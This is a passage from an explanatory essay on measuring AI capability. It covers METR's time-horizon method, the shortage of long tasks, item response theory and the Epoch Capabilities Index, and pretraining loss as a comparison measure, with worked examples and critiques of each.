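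Self-favouring questions matter most when one developer has several entries. Four of the six players were Claude models, so the contest may have contained many questions that suited Claude models. This can't explain the gap between the two Sonnet models, since both are Claude models.

The method works only while some players can write questions that others get wrong. A model that can run code solves all of these puzzles easily, and if every player can run code, every match is a draw. Models may also share a weakness that none of their questions test. Gould and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of checkable task, which would help with both problems, but people would have to design those tasks.

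### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, not the time the model takes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method as METR applied it to 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task has a program that marks the result. Software engineers typically made about four attempts at a task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then tried the tasks several times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

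log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A better model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is the value of t for which log₂ t = α / β.

Suppose α is 3 and β is 0.6. Then log₂ t is 5 at the horizon, so the horizon is 32 minutes. The model has an 86% chance of success on a four-minute task and a 24% chance on a two-hour one. Someone who needs it to succeed 80% of the time can only give it tasks of up to about six and a half minutes.

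The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, but the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks, so the two rates needn't match exactly.

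A fixed test would have missed most of this growth. With β at 0.6, a model with a horizon of 27 hours should pass about 95% of one-hour tasks. Doubling the horizon again, to 54 hours, would raise that score by only 2 percentage points.

### The shortage of long tasks

A time horizon has no upper limit, but measuring a long one requires long tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

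That was soon too few. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). The model passed so many tasks that the curve's 50% point fell where there was little data. Cotra, who works at METR, called the benchmark nearly saturated. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

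Long tasks also take a lot of work to time. If horizons keep growing tenfold each year, the best models will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 27,000 hours of skilled work, or more than 13 person-years, and models might be able to complete longer tasks before the timing was finished.

Evaluators can guess how long a task would take people instead of timing them. In MirrorCode, the benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, AI can already rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's Tom Adamczewski guessed on the organization's podcast that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to do this without AI, but he called the guess extremely speculative. The test reliably shows that a model completed the task, but a time horizon based on his guess would be just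 as speculative.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis with different assumptions to test how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

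The growth rate is more robust because an error that changes every task's human time by the same factor cancels out. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles, but the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. An error that grows with task length would still distort the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would affect the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to check.

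Equal ratios in human time also don't always mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, which predicted models' results on unseen tasks better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects comparisons with older models such as GPT-4, which has a horizon of 4 minutes. Nobody knows whether the curve flattens again for tasks that take people several weeks.

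Long time horizons on software tasks don't carry over to all kinds of work. METR also tried tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Either task might take a person a day, but a horizon of 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers is weak evidence of how well a model would do it.

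### Joining many benchmarks

Instead of timing people, evaluators can estimate difficulty from the models' own results. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, assumes that the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task or benchmark, and a determines how sharply the score rises with ability. When a is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a task in place of the opponent. METR's curve has the same form, with difficulty based on the time humans take to complete a task.

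The formula lets researchers compare models that have never taken the same test. For example, if model A has taken only an easy benchmark and model C only a hard one, researchers can still compare them using the results of model B, which has taken both.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 90% | 20% |
| C | – | 60% |

If a is 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty is set to 0, A's score of 50% gives it an ability of 0, and B's 90% gives it an ability of log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. B scores only 20% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 1.39 above B's ability, at 3.58. C scores 60% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 0.41 above that difficulty, at 3.99. The formula predicts that C would score 98% on the easy benchmark and A about 3% on the hard one.

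The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B specialises in the kind of question on the hard benchmark, the benchmark looks easier than it is, and C's ability is underestimated. A real index reduces this risk by using many models that have been tested on several of the same benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to a large collection of benchmarks. Like an Elo scale, it has no natural zero or unit, so when Epoch AI introduced it in 2025, it set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. When a benchmark saturates, Epoch AI can add a harder one and place it on the same scale using the results of models tested on both. Nguyen and Fithian contrast the index with the time horizon, which has units that people understand but can't easily combine unrelated benchmarks.

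The formula can't recover information that a saturated test doesn't contain. With a at 1, going from 98% to 99% raises the estimated ability by 0.70, about 18 times as much as going from 50% to 51%. On GPQA Diamond, one percentage point is two questions, so luck on two questions could look like a large gain in ability. If faulty tasks put a benchmark's noise ceiling at 94%, the basic formula gives even a flawless model an ability of only 2.75. A model that gets everything right on every benchmark has no finite estimate, so the index keeps needing new tests that the best models partly fail.

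People also use the index to measure how fast models are improving, a more demanding use than ranking them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report on Anthropic that did this. METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

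Saying that progress is "twice as fast" means something only if every point on the index is the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units in this way, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Suppose three models released a year apart have abilities of 1, 2 and 4 on some scale. The second gain is twice the first, so progress seems to have doubled in speed. If we take logarithms to base 2, the same models have abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and progress seems steady. Only the order of the models is the same on both scales.

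Item response theory gives a point a fixed meaning, since its formula assumes that each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given task by the same amount. This is only a partial answer, because the choice of formula is an assumption. The claim that progress has sped up is more convincing when separate measures, such as the time horizon, also show a speedup.

Agreement between measures can mislead if they cover the same skills. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, so models are easier to train and test on them. The index also combines all abilities into one score, so two models can have the same score but different strengths, as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 do on Epoch AI's hand-graded work.

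Converting the index into hours of human work can also confuse readers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such conversions with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure the converted horizons, and the companies may define tasks and success differently, so the ratios don't show that METR's own measurements are wrong. But they are a good reason not to treat a converted index score as the length of project a model can handle at work.

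### Predicting unseen text

Language models start out by learning to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Evaluators can measure how well they do this on text they have never seen. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, and its overall loss is the average:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ

Suppose a model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Its average loss is 0.83, using natural logarithms, and the last token accounts for more than two-thirds of it. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.3, so loss is also called log-perplexity.

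Measuring a model's loss doesn't require anyone to write an answer key, because the text itself is the ground truth, and a few million tokens give a very precise score. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use loss to compare models and as a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, points out that a better predictor is also a better compressor, since text to which a model assigns high probability takes fewer bits to store. He considers progress on compression the key to understanding advances in AI.

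OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of code from its own software. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses are natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and the model with the 0.76 loss gave it 47%.

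*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. At the faster rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70, where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities, in about five or six months.

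The acceleration is striking, but the second line covers less than a year and can include only a few models. The first line is also a rough summary. At 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by less than 0.1 in about four years, and the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Most of the later models on that line must therefore have improved little or not at all on this measure, even though they did much better than GPT-4 on benchmarks.

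Loss measures only the base model, before developers train it to follow instructions and reason. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning step by step doesn't reduce the loss. Yet o1 did much better than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, largely because it reasoned before it answered. Loss also doesn't measure whether a model can use tools, detect its own mistakes or keep working on a task for hours.

Loss is also an average over very different tokens. If it falls by 0.01, the model may have become slightly better at predicting every token, including brackets and indentation. Or its loss may have fallen by 1 on one token in a hundred, and those tokens could be the steps in the code that require understanding. The second change would probably matter much more to a user, but both give the same score.

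Researchers therefore have to learn from observation how loss relates to ability. People gave mathematics problems to a model with a loss of 0.76, which is how OpenAI knows it was good at mathematics. OpenAI's forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 extrapolates from that experience to models that nobody has tested yet.

Loss also has a lower limit, although nobody knows where it is. Even a perfect predictor can't know which of several equally good names a programmer will choose for a variable. As models approach this limit, the differences in loss between them will shrink, as differences in accuracy do near the top of a test.

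Comparing models from different developers would be harder than comparing OpenAI's models with each other. All the models would have to predict the same text. They divide text into tokens differently, so evaluators would need to calculate the loss per character or per byte. OpenAI's code favors OpenAI's models, which may have learned from similar code. If OpenAI published the code, contamination could also distort the results.

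Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that loss is exactly the right basis for agreements to pace AI development, but thinks it is much better than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. For such an agreement, an outside body could run every developer's base model on its own private collection of new text. Developers would have to give that body access to their base models, which outsiders rarely get.
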